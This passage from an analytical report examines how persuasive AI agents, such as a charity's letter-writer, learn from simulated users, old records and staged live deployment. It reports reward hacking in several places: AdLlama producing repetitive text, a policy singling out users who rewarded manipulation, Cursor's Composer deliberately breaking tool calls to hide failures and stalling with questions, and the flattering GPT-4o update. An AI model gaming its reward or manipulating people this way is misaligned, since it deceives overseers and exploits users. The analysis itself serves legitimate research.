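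The simulators' feedback was also too positive. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A policy trained on such ratings gains little reward for fixing what annoys real people, because the simulator's ratings barely penalise it.

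Replacing the ratings with an automatic check of the outcome doesn't solve this. The benchmark's check compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Better models weren't reliably better simulators. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found, some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tried this on only 50 tasks, and a better prompt may exist.

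All these figures come from paid American participants acting out a customer's problem. A customer also wants the agent to succeed, unlike many targets of persuasion. *DiPS* (2026) comes closer to persuasion, with experiments in which AI operators tried to convince residents to evacuate. The residents were first simulated and then played by people. The overall rate of agreement was similar in both cases. However, the two simpler methods easily convinced two of the simulated characters, Bob and Mary, whereas the people who played them responded much better to the more elaborate method that the paper proposes. Because a learner improves by comparing methods, a simulator that gets the average right can still lead it to choose the wrong method.

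Measures of the gap between simulated and real users can miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested four published sets of measures by planting ten faults in simulated users and checking whether each set gave the faulty users lower scores. The simulated users were working with AI agents on things like web apps and games. One faulty user approved broken work, for example, and another pursued the wrong goal. The best sets caught six of the ten faults, and the set adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* caught none. All four missed a user who favoured one particular agent. The researchers then designed new measures that caught all ten faults, and used them to compare six simulators. No simulator was best at all three things measured: ranking agents correctly, behaving like users as a group and staying true to the individual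 user.

### Building better simulated people

The obvious remedy is to train simulators on how real people behave. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, did this in three steps. They first trained a model to predict the human side of real conversations. They then taught it to produce a private reason before each reply, using a dataset in which people had explained why they sent each message. Finally, they rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits of real users, such as keeping their criteria to themselves, changing them partway through and not answering clarifying questions.

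On the same kind of customer-service tasks, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. With simulators built for the purpose, its success rate stayed within 10.3 points of the rate with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from those conversations, GPT-5.5's greater skill may explain part of the higher success rate with commercial models.

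Agents that practised on the new simulator also did better than agents that practised on GPT-5.5, averaging 29.5 points compared with 26.1 across eight environments. They scored higher with each of nine unfamiliar users. All nine were models, so this is weaker evidence than Suh and colleagues' test on people.

Another approach tells the simulator how to change its mind. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took formulas from psychology and economics for how people respond to evidence. The standard of comparison is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct new probability. People often move less far than that, and one formula describes this as

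new belief = c × old belief + (1 − c) × belief under Bayes' rule

where c runs from 0 to 1 and measures how stubborn the person is. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20% chance that a project works, and then reads a report that would be four times as likely if it did. Bayes' rule takes her to 50%. With c at 0.5 she gets only to 35%. Another formula lets people give too much or too little weight to the evidence or to their earlier belief, and a third lets them trade accuracy against the comfort of staying near their old view.

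Large models could follow such formulas from a prompt, but small ones needed training, which reduced one model's average error by about a quarter for degrees of bias that were not in its training. The researchers then trained persuaders to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. In tests where the listeners were again models, persuaders that had practised on a mixture of simulated decision-makers changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that had practised only on perfectly rational ones.

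The researchers also used the court records to compare simulated verdicts with real ones. They fitted one of the formulas to the verdicts from each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases. For the stronger models, prompts with the fitted formula matched the real verdicts 4.7% to 9.1% better than prompts that described a persona. Fitting the formula to real verdicts gave it an advantage, but it also shows how a developer could use records of real decisions to adjust a simulator.

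Simulated users in persuasion training also need to resist pressure realistically. *UserLM-R1* (2026) notes that the usual tests assume a cooperative agent, and adds 220 cases in which the agent uses tactics such as false urgency and appeals to sunk costs to make the simulated user abandon its goals. If a simulated donor gives in to false urgency more easily than a real one, the policy will learn to invent deadlines. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) identifies bias, behavioural drift and sensitivity to prompt wording as further problems.

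### Reactions that nobody has recorded

A simulator that imitated donors' replies perfectly could still fail to predict who renews. It can learn to predict replies because conversation records contain so many of them, but few records connect a particular letter with what its reader did a year later. Without such records, the simulator has to rely on general ideas about people. These can be wrong even when experts share them, as professional fundraisers were wrong about thank-you calls. A simulator that had learned from their advice might make the same wrong prediction, and a policy that practised on it would then learn to spend the charity's money on calls.

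More practice doesn't correct an error in how simulated people respond. Suppose a second reminder lowers renewals by three percentage points among real donors but raises them by one point among simulated donors. Training on a million simulated years would produce a very precise estimate of the one-point rise, and the policy would learn to send the reminder.

A simulator can still correctly predict how people will respond in situations that nobody has recorded. It may have learned from other settings that people leave organisations that pester them, and apply this correctly to a new kind of letter. But the charity can't tell which predictions are correct until the year is over. Training also pushes the policy towards exploiting the wrong ones, since a letter that works only on simulated donors earns as much reward as one that also works on real donors. Williams and colleagues' policy, for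 instance, learned to identify the few simulated users who rewarded manipulation. Suh and colleagues note that a simulator has to stay realistic as the policy changes, which is difficult because the policy's new letters look less and less like the recorded ones.

A simulator arguably doesn't have to be right about everything, because developers can have the system practise on many different simulated people and check the simulators against a small sample of real ones. If a policy works on stubborn, trusting and forgetful simulated donors, it will probably work on real donors who fall somewhere among them. Some evidence on predicting people supports this. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues grouped their tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its success rates with people by 9.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.1 points between two groups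 of people. GPT-4o therefore predicted outcomes almost as well as a second group of people would have, although it wrote quite differently.

Small human samples are also affordable. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares simulated conversations with a human sample of 84. The human persuaders earned a dollar for every 20 percentage points they moved their partner's support, up to five dollars. *DiPS* used people's responses to revise its simulator.

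Using a variety of simulators helps only if they make different mistakes. In Phan and colleagues' comparison, success rates with the three leading commercial models differed by no more than two percentage points, but all were about 20 points above the human figure, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy. Simulators trained on similar text may also make the same errors about what makes donors loyal.

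The size of the human sample depends on what the developer wants to check. About 360 conversations are enough to measure an agent's success rate to within five percentage points. But checking a simulator's prediction about a slow outcome, such as a small rise in gifts or renewals from a new letter, takes as many donors and as long a wait as the experiment the simulator was meant to replace.

The charity could still benefit from running one such experiment a year, using the results to correct the simulator, and letting the policy practise for thousands of rounds before the next experiment. During that practice the policy would drift away from the letters the experiment had tested, and the charity would not find out whether the correction still held until the next renewals came in.

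## Learning from records of past interactions

The charity already has a ten-year-old donor file that shows who received which letter, who gave, and who was still giving ten years later. Because these results are already recorded, a computer can go through the whole file in an afternoon instead of waiting ten years.

Researchers call records of past interactions offline data. Learning from them is off-policy, meaning one policy learns from the results of another. On-policy learning uses the results of the current policy's own messages, so the learner has to wait for those results.

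Records also contain long conversations, which a beginner would need several rounds to reach. An experienced fundraiser keeps some donors talking, so her files may include conversations that reach a twentieth exchange.

The drawback is that the charity has to study letters it posted ten years ago to learn how a letter affects ten years of giving. If donors' tastes have changed since then, the estimate may be precise, but it will describe how donors used to respond.

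A well-known public example is UCI KDD Archive's *KDD Cup 1998 Data*, from a competition to predict the returns from a charity's direct mail. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the dataset as covering 23 periods and 95,412 lapsed donors to a charity for American veterans with spinal injuries or disease. In each period, the charity sent each donor one of 11 types of mailing or nothing, so the dataset contains over two million decisions with known results.

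### Three ways to use a record

The simplest method is imitation. The charity picks out the letters that led to gifts and trains a model to write similar ones. The model copies everything in those letters, including the parts that had no effect, and learns nothing from the letters that failed.

Imitation can also go wrong when there are many good ways to do something. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, trained models on 1,600 recorded conversations in which pharmacists questioned customers about their symptoms. A small model that learned to imitate the pharmacist's next question got worse at choosing questions. The share of its questions that aimed precisely at something the pharmacist went on to find out fell from 13% to 8%. Two pharmacists may ask the same questions in different orders, but imitation treats the recorded order as the only right one.

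The researchers got better results by using the rest of each conversation. At every turn, a second language model used the later turns to list what the pharmacist still had to learn. The policy received a reward for asking a question about an item on the list, if it also chose correctly between continuing and stopping. This raised the share of precise questions to 41%. A live system couldn't receive this reward when it asked a question, because the rest of the conversation wouldn't have happened yet.

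The reward measured agreement with pharmacists, so the model also picked up their habits, such as finishing in three to five turns. The reward would not have encouraged it to ask about allergies where the pharmacists had not. In a live service run by Alibaba, a larger version turned conversations into purchases at 1.87 times the rate of a human service. That comparison used historical data, so the two groups of customers may have differed.

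A second method is to train a reward model on recorded results, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their 56,283 persuasion chats. The policy can then write new messages and get an immediate score for each. Unlike a policy that imitates the records, it can try things that nobody in them did, although the scores become less reliable as its messages become less like the recorded ones.

Offline reinforcement learning goes further and estimates what each message leads to later in the conversation:

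value of a message = reward now + value of the best message that could follow

This lets the learner combine parts of different conversations. Suppose one fundraiser was good at winning trust and bad at asking for money, and another was the reverse. Neither got many gifts, so there are few complete successes to imitate. But if the second fundraiser's donors sometimes reached the same point in the conversation as the first's, the learner can infer that the first fundraiser's opening followed by the second's request should succeed.

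Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) applied this to charity appeals in *Planning without Search*. They trained a small network to predict where a given approach would lead, using 2,500 dialogues in which a language model asked for up to $2 for Save the Children and got an average of 21 cents. In one dialogue, GPT-4 was about to tell a sceptical donor about the charity's achievements. The network estimated an 11% chance that the donor would become interested and a 58% chance that the donor would stay unconvinced. GPT-4 offered financial accounts instead. With the network's help, GPT-4 raised an average of 87 cents, compared with 54 cents when it planned on its own.

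The learner therefore did far better than the agent in its records. However, the donors in both the records and the test were simulated, because the researchers considered real donation amounts "a very noisy signal". Using records of old donations removes the wait for results, but luck affected those donations as much as it affects new ones.

### Writing advertisements from old clicks

Meta has tested a reward model built from records on a very large scale. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. Advertisers on Facebook had long been able to submit several wordings of one ad, with the same picture and target audience. The researchers collected about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text, and trained a reward model to predict which ad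 in each pair had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

The reward model picked the right ad in 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing, which was still accurate enough to train on. During training, AdLlama wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring text more likely, so no Facebook user had to see an ad at this stage.

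After a certain point in training, the scores kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. To deal with this, the researchers used a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgments to choose an earlier version of the model.

They then ran a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers. Some had AdLlama, and the rest had a model that had learned only by imitating selected ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though the data fit any increase from about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also ran more versions of each ad, about 20 in total compared with 17. Some of the gain may have come from giving Facebook more versions to choose from, since it favours those that perform best.

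Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, which advertisers usually want, but even in Facebook's records purchases were too sparse and noisy, so they used clicks. The test measured only clicks, and more clicks would indicate more sales only if clicks met the conditions for a valid short-term signal.

The AdLlama paper describes the model's training as a single round, with no chance to try new kinds of ads and learn from the response. Facebook would have to wait for results from AdLlama's own ads before it could run a second round.

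### Records of conversations

Unlike an ad, a negotiator has to respond to what the other side says. Alibaba's travel company Fliggy has an AI agent that calls hotel managers and tries to persuade them to change their prices. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained the agent on 6,632 examples, most of them labelled by language experts and human negotiators. A reward model learned from these examples which replies people preferred. A second language model judged qualities such as tone and whether the agent had completed every stage of the call, and simple rules checked prices and banned phrases.

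The researchers combined the three so that the reward model stayed in charge:

total reward = reward model's score × (1 ± E/100)

E is the combined score from the judge and the rules, limited to between −100 and 100. The sign is plus when the reward model's score is positive and minus when it is negative, so good behaviour always improves the score. The extra checks can double a score or reduce it to zero, but they can't make a bad score good. When the agent made a new kind of mistake, such as using an internal company term, the developers could add a rule and continue training without collecting new examples.

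In a live test on 9,653 conversations, the agent reached agreement on 25.3% of its price requests, compared with 19.3% for the older system. Zeng and colleagues say this is about as good as the company's human negotiators. The test did not compare the agent with a language model trained in another way, so it did not measure how much of the gain came from the mixed rewards. The training rewards came mainly from opinions about good negotiating rather than from the results of deals. This avoided waiting for outcomes, but it limited the agent to learning what experts already believed.

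Ordinary chat logs contain free feedback from users. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied over a million conversations with ChatGPT and found that 26.5% of users' messages repeated an earlier request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. The researchers had a model use this feedback to rewrite the replies that had prompted it, and then trained the model to prefer the rewrites. In another version, a reward model chose between replies using a summary of the user's past preferences. Ten people preferred the trained models' replies to the original model's 73% to 74% of the time.

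However, the researchers kept only the users' half of the logs. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, they had another model, Llama, write new replies for the assistant's half. As a result, a user's request for a shorter answer from ChatGPT could appear in the training data after a Llama reply that was already short. The feedback was noisy in other ways too. In an automated comparison, the first method gained 23.4 percentage points when the data was filtered for quality, but only 2.5 without the filter.

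Both methods improved a helpful assistant rather than a persuader, and both relied on a fixed set of conversations. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users, but they left that to future work.

### What the file leaves out

A charity's donor file records what each donor did after the letter she received. The charity wants to know what she would have done after a different letter, which nobody observed.

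Other donors are not a reliable comparison because the charity didn't choose at random who got which letter. Suppose regular donors renew at a rate of 60% and occasional donors at 20%, whichever letter they receive, and the charity sent a personal letter mostly to regular donors.

| Letter | Regular donors | Occasional donors | Renewals | Renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 900 | 100 | 560 | 56% |
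| Standard | 100 | 900 | 240 | 24% |

The personal letter appears to more than double renewals, though it has no effect. The charity can correct this by comparing regular donors only with other regular donors. This doesn't work if the fundraiser chose people for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a friendly chat at an event. A bigger file wouldn't help, because it would contain the same bias.

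*Autonomous CRM Control via CLV Approximation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) may have had this problem with the veterans' charity data. It compared recorded mailings that matched a learned policy's recommendations with those that didn't, and found response rates of 30.9% and 11.8% respectively. But the charity had presumably sent different mailings to different kinds of donor, so the policy may have matched the mailings that went to generous people. Even a random policy scored 18.9%, compared with the file's average of 12.6%, so something other than good recommendations seems to raise scores under this method.

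That file also leaves out anyone who gave in the 12 months before the last mailing, including people persuaded by a letter sent during that time. A learner could therefore conclude that the most effective letters from that year had no effect.

AdLlama's records were better in this respect because each pair of ads had the same target audience. But the Facebook tool that produced the records showed the better-performing text more often while the ads were running, so the two texts may not have reached quite the same people.

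Other strategies are missing because nobody tried them. The learner has to estimate their value, and it tends to choose the ones it has overestimated. Suppose each of 100 untried letters would bring gifts from 2% of donors, and the learner's estimates are typically wrong by half a percentage point. The highest estimate will be about 3.3%, so a learner that picks that letter will predict a large improvement and get none. Sending the letter would produce results that correct the mistake, but a learner limited to a fixed file can't do that.

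The usual remedy is to stay close to what the records contain. *DiPS* used a form of offline reinforcement learning that never estimates the value of an untried action. The system learned from recorded evacuation calls, and at each turn it chose which past operator's style to adopt. When people played the residents, it persuaded 44 out of 54, while a language model with no such training persuaded 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method is also conservative, because the system could only choose among styles that operators had already used.

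### Weighting the records

Before sending a new policy's letters to real donors, a charity would like to estimate from its records how well they would do. This is off-policy evaluation. The standard method, importance weighting, counts a recorded conversation more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. For each message, it calculates

ratio = chance that the new policy sends this message / chance that the old policy sent it

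The weight of a conversation is the product of the ratios for all its messages. Multiplying each conversation's result by its weight and averaging the products gives an estimate that is right on average, as long as the old policy had some chance of sending every message the new one might send.

The product grows quickly with the number of turns. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to choose each recorded message, the weight is about 58 after 10 turns and 3,300 after 20. Most other conversations then have almost no effect on the estimate, which depends on a few donors.

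Suppose the old policy chose between a warm message and a brisk one by tossing a coin, and the new policy chooses the warm one 75% of the time. Each warm message then multiplies the weight by 1.5 and each brisk one by 0.5. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 30,000 recorded conversations it comes to roughly this:

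| Turns | Weight if every message was warm | Effective number of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 24,000 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 58 | 3,200 |
| 20 | 3,300 | 350 |

At the Danish charity's response rate of 0.4%, 350 conversations would contain one or two gifts. The two policies aren't even very different, since they differ only in how often they send each of the same two messages.

For a language model, the problem starts within a single message, because the probability of writing a letter is the product of the probabilities of all its words. If the new policy is 1% more likely to choose each of 200 word fragments, the ratio for the whole letter is about 7. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that a few samples can then dominate an update to the model. Treating each turn as a unit helps, but *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance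 Sampling* (2025) found that large variation in the weights still severely destabilised training on long tasks.

Developers often cap the weights. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used a cap of 50, which hardly any weights reached because the study evaluated each turn separately. The paper did not claim to provide an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-term value. If the charity applied the same cap to whole conversations, a conversation with a weight of 3,300 would count for only 50. The estimate would be steadier, but it would largely discount the conversations most like those the new policy would have.

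The health-coaching study also had to estimate from its logs how likely the old policy was to choose each action. This is much harder when people wrote the letters, since nobody knows how likely a fundraiser was to choose one sentence over another.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the variation by combining weights with predictions. For a single message, their estimate is

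predicted result for the new policy + weight × (actual result − predicted result)

The weight now multiplies only the prediction error, so good predictions make the estimate much steadier. But even a perfect model of donors can't predict exactly who will give. If it correctly estimates a 2% chance that someone will give, and she does, the error is still 98% of a gift. The variation from these errors grows with the square of the weights, and Jiang and Li proved that no unbiased method can remove it without further assumptions about how people behave.

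The researchers tested their method on the veterans' charity data, where each donor's history has 22 steps. The
 records didn't show how a new mailing policy would have performed, so the researchers fitted a simulator to them and checked their estimates against the behavior of simulated donors. Their method came closest to the simulator's results, but a charity relying on it would be trusting a test that used no real donors' responses to a new policy.

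A cautious developer can switch to a new policy only when even a pessimistic estimate of its performance beats that of the old policy. In a simple driving task, Jiang and Li found that policies that differed much from the old one rarely passed this test under ordinary importance weighting, although most of them were better. More of them passed under Jiang and Li's own method, which was about as safe. In long conversations, where the weights vary more, records may be enough to justify a slightly warmer letter but not a new way of dealing with donors.

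### The largest record

Language models have already learned from a far larger record than any donor file. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, they learn to predict the next word in a collection of human writing that includes letters and their replies, transcripts of negotiations, arguments on forums, novels about con men and manuals for salespeople. The correct next word is already in the text, so training doesn't require waiting for anyone to respond. The text can even include consequences that took years to appear, as when a memoir describes how a lie eventually destroyed a friendship.

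This seems to give models a good deal of social skill before they practise on anyone. In Hong and colleagues' charity task, GPT-4 with only a prompt raised 54 cents per simulated donor, while GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, raised 31 cents after offline training on the 2,500 dialogues. General ability was worth more than records of the task, though GPT-4's advantage also came partly from later training in following instructions. Similarly, the untrained model in *DiPS* persuaded 42 of the 54 residents without any evacuation calls to learn from. A one-line instruction also helped Hackenburg and colleagues' open models as much as the reward model did, which suggests that those models could already argue from evidence.

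For four of the evacuation characters, *DiPS* compared its AI operators with human operators from earlier studies and found that the humans persuaded more residents (89%, compared with 72% for the AI operators). The AI operators wrote plausible sentences but often failed to make a concrete commitment, such as sending a vehicle for a stranded group, and they did worse when residents departed from the expected script. Different people played the residents in the two sets of calls, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

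A model that learns to predict text also doesn't necessarily learn which social strategies work. It can learn from sales manuals how to create a sense of urgency, but the manuals may be wrong about the effects. Most published letters appear without a record of what their readers did next. Novelists invent their characters' responses, and people who describe how they persuaded others may not know why they succeeded.

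Pretraining text contains little about people who ignore fundraising letters. People write when they are pleased, angry or curious, but someone who reads an appeal and throws it away leaves no text. Almost no one on the Danish charity's list responded, and a model trained on thousands of replies to fundraising letters can still learn little about the people who didn't. The charity's own records show that these people didn't give, but not why, or how they would respond to a kind of letter they have never received.

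## Learning during staged deployment

The charity has to send a kind of letter donors have never received to find out how they respond to it. In staged deployment, it limits the damage from a bad letter by sending it to a few donors first, and to more only if the results are good. These results are on-policy, so the charity doesn't need a simulator or a correction for data collected under an old policy.

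### The live loop

A typical live loop runs like this:

1. The developer serves users a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model.
2. Software logs how people react.
3. A program turns the logs into rewards.
4. The training algorithm updates the weights.
5. The developer runs the new checkpoint through a fixed set of tests, in case something has obviously got worse.
6. A random share of users gets the new checkpoint, and the rest keep the old one.
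7. The developer compares the two groups.
8. If the new checkpoint did better, more users get it. If not, the developer withdraws it.

Faster computers and better software shorten the update delay, which is the time spent on scoring, updating, testing and releasing. They don't shorten the logging or the comparison, because both require waiting for people to respond. The outcome delay therefore occurs twice, before the update to obtain the rewards and after it to see whether the update helped. A charity that judges its letters by the gifts they bring in needs about 60 days to train on one batch and confirm any improvement.

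The charity can recover some of this time by using the comparison's results as training data for the next update. However, if a cautious first stage gives the new policy to only 1% of donors, only 1% of the results are on-policy, which leaves the learner little to learn from.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

The best-documented fast loop trains Composer, Cursor's model for editing code on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how each cycle collects billions of tokens from people using the current checkpoint, converts their reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and runs the tests. The cycle takes about five hours, and programmers usually react within an hour of an edit.

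Cursor keeps the cycle short partly so that its data stay on-policy or nearly so. Even then, the signal is noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make training harder still, and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A charity on this schedule would have released another 144 checkpoints by the time the first one's 30-day gift results were complete.

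Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. After the training, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the programmers' code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The company did not publish margins of error or the number of training rounds behind these gains, so outsiders cannot tell how much a single round contributes.

This example comes from coding, where a programmer wants the edit to work, can run it to find out, and complains if it fails. Problems in persuasion are less likely to be reported, because a donor who feels pressured has little reason to complain.

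Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a programmer's computer very well. Jackson and colleagues turned to live users because people are much harder to simulate than computers, and simulated users introduce errors. For a system that writes to donors, the donor is nearly all of the environment that would have to be simulated.

Composer also found two ways to hack its reward. One involved "tool calls", the formatted commands it uses to read files and run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call, so Composer learned to break one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from counting. Cursor now scores those examples as failures.

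In the other, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. Editing rates would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

A charity could easily repeat the mistake of discarding examples by calculating the gift rate without donors who unsubscribe. A policy can then raise that rate by annoying unpromising donors until they leave the list.

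Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit every part of the system, but they also think it is more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users notice that their work isn't done, and each hack becomes a bug report. This argument is good for code but much weaker for fundraising, where donors whom the policy drove away don't file reports, and those it misled about the charity's spending may never find out.

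Cursor also expects its feedback to slow down. As agents take on longer tasks in the background, they may return to the user only every few hours. Feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of one edit. This would bring Cursor slightly closer to the charity's situation.

### Three rewards for one robot

In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tried live learning with the general public. They placed 28-centimetre-tall humanoid robots beside the floor maps on two floors of a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, the robots gave directions and chatted with passers-by. They had six speaking styles, which combined three speeds (slow, normal or fast) with two levels of detail (concise or detailed).

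The robots chose a style by Thompson sampling, the method Spotify used for podcasts. For each style, the method keeps a range of plausible success rates, described by

success rate ~ Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

which is a curve that narrows as results accumulate. Before each encounter it draws one rate at random from each style's curve, and the robot uses the style with the highest draw. In one part of the study, the slow, concise style succeeded in three of its first five trials and the slow, detailed style in none. After so few trials the two curves still overlap, so in a straight choice between them the method would pick the detailed style about 3% of the time.

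The researchers ran the learning three times, with a different definition of success each time.

| What counted as success | Highest success rate | Style used most |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor rated the encounter 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal, concise (63.3%) | Normal, detailed (50.0% of encounters) |
| Conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks | Normal, concise (39.2%) | Normal, concise (30.8%) |
| At least two exchanges | Fast, detailed (59.8%) | Slow, concise (42.4%) |

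Some of these wins are too narrow to mean much. Under the two-exchange reward, the slow, concise style succeeded 59.6% of the time, almost as often as the winner. Fast, detailed speech shows a clearer contrast. It was among the best styles at keeping people talking, but it failed in all eight of its trials when the reward was a proper ending, apparently because it held people's attention without letting them finish.

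All three rewards were available as soon as the encounter ended, so the robots could learn after every conversation. Visitors entered their ratings on a tablet, and three of the researchers watched by video and voted on the other two rewards. But the robots' main job was giving directions, and none of the rewards measured whether visitors found the shop they had asked about. Song and colleagues note that a goal such as repeat visits would need methods that can handle delayed rewards.

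The study doesn't show how much the learning improved the robots. The researchers ran a version that chose styles at random, but they ran it mostly on holidays, when the visitors were different, so they judged the comparison unfair.

### Getting more from each reaction

A robot in a mall can try another style on the next passer-by, but an assistant working for one person usually gets only one reaction to each task before that person moves on, so it doesn't learn whether another approach would have worked better. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a way to learn more from that one reaction.

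Their system copies the files before the task begins. The assistant does the task, and the user gives one score and a comment. Later, when the computer is idle, the assistant makes seven more attempts on fresh copies of the saved files. A frozen copy of the original model turns the user's feedback into a marking scheme and marks all seven attempts. Training then reinforces the better ones. This comparison excludes the user's score because the model marks more generously than users do.

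The researchers tested this on long streams of tasks with simulated users. The table shows a small model's average gain over an untrained copy across the whole stream, in points out of 100.

| Training method | 1,800 research tasks | 2,000 office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only from the attempt the user scored | +5.6 | −0.4 |
| Adding seven self-marked attempts | +10.7 | +4.5 |

The model's marks don't have to be very accurate. An error that affects all seven attempts equally does no harm, because it leaves their order unchanged. Tan and colleagues proved that choosing among several attempts beats making one whenever

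gain from having more attempts to choose from > 2 × largest remaining error in the marks

If the best of seven attempts is typically 10 points better than a single one, the marks can be wrong by almost 5 points. The method also needed less feedback. On research tasks, it nearly matched the simpler method's final test score after about 500 pieces of feedback instead of 1,800.

After every reply, a charity could have its model write seven alternative letters. But the charity can't test them on the donor as she was before she read the first letter, so the model would have to guess from one reply how she would have responded to the others. A complaint about length is useful evidence about shorter letters, but a reply like "Not this year" doesn't help. The marks given to the alternative letters would have much larger errors than marks for spreadsheets, perhaps too large for the method to help,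 and the charity would still wait just as long for each reply.

### When learning from users makes a model worse

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested a very small language model in a simulated online shop. The model handled 30 requests a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. In year-long runs where the model also considered the user's comments when judging itself, its final score was 5.

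A separate model that only read users' reactions did better, provided it could tell when they were just being polite. One simulated shopper asked for a pair of loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. An early version of the model gave this reaction the top score. In three of the five runs with that version, the assistant learned from between one and three such reactions on the first night, had almost stopped completing purchases by the next day, and never recovered.

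A later version ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results from true outcomes. But there were only about two clear verdicts a day, and by day 60 the scores of those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. Very few of their lessons were wrong, and Kongsilp could not explain the decline.

Reading people correctly doesn't help if they don't know what happened. In a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the agent for work it had not done. Of the conversations that the reader accepted as successes, 80% were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%. Most of those successes came from airline tasks, and the model may have lost skill at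 other tasks.

These models are very small by current standards, and in the shop nearly all they gained or lost was the habit of completing a purchase. Bigger models might take longer to degrade, but they would still get the same misleading replies. Many people decline to give by writing "thank you for your kind letter", and if the charity's system counts that as a success, updating it more often will make it worse sooner.

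Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, because "actions carry no courtesy". Actions are better evidence than words, but they often come later.

### How long each stage should last

If a charity waits 30 days for gifts at each stage, a three-stage release takes 90 days. Shorter stages finish sooner, but a harmful policy then reaches more people before anyone can see the harm. In the table's example, a charity with 100,000 donors uses a new policy with 1,000 of them, then 10,000, then everyone.

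| Length of each stage | Total time | Donors reached before a harm that shows after 20 days | Donors reached before a harm that shows after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 9 days | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 14 days | 42 days | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 days | 90 days | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 year | 3 years | 1,000 | 1,000 |

No charity will take three years to release a letter-writing policy, so in practice a charity will use the policy with all its donors before it knows how the policy affects renewals.

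A long stage can also miss harm if it includes too few donors. With most of the list as a comparison group, the Danish charity needs about 400 donors to detect a doubling of its 2% unsubscribe rate, but about 9,000 to detect a fall in the gift rate from 0.4% to 0.2%. The first stage of 1,000 donors is therefore large enough to detect a doubling in unsubscriptions but not a halving of gifts, however long the charity waits. Unsubscriptions are also worth watching closely because they probably come within days of the letter and may be the earliest sign of lasting damage.

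Staged deployment reaches more users at each stage, much like the growing rounds recommended in bandit theory. That schedule limits the reward lost during learning, but it doesn't protect against harm that appears after a round has ended. Staged release also doesn't help if every stage measures the wrong thing. For example, users' approval in an early trial helped the flattering GPT-4o update reach the public.

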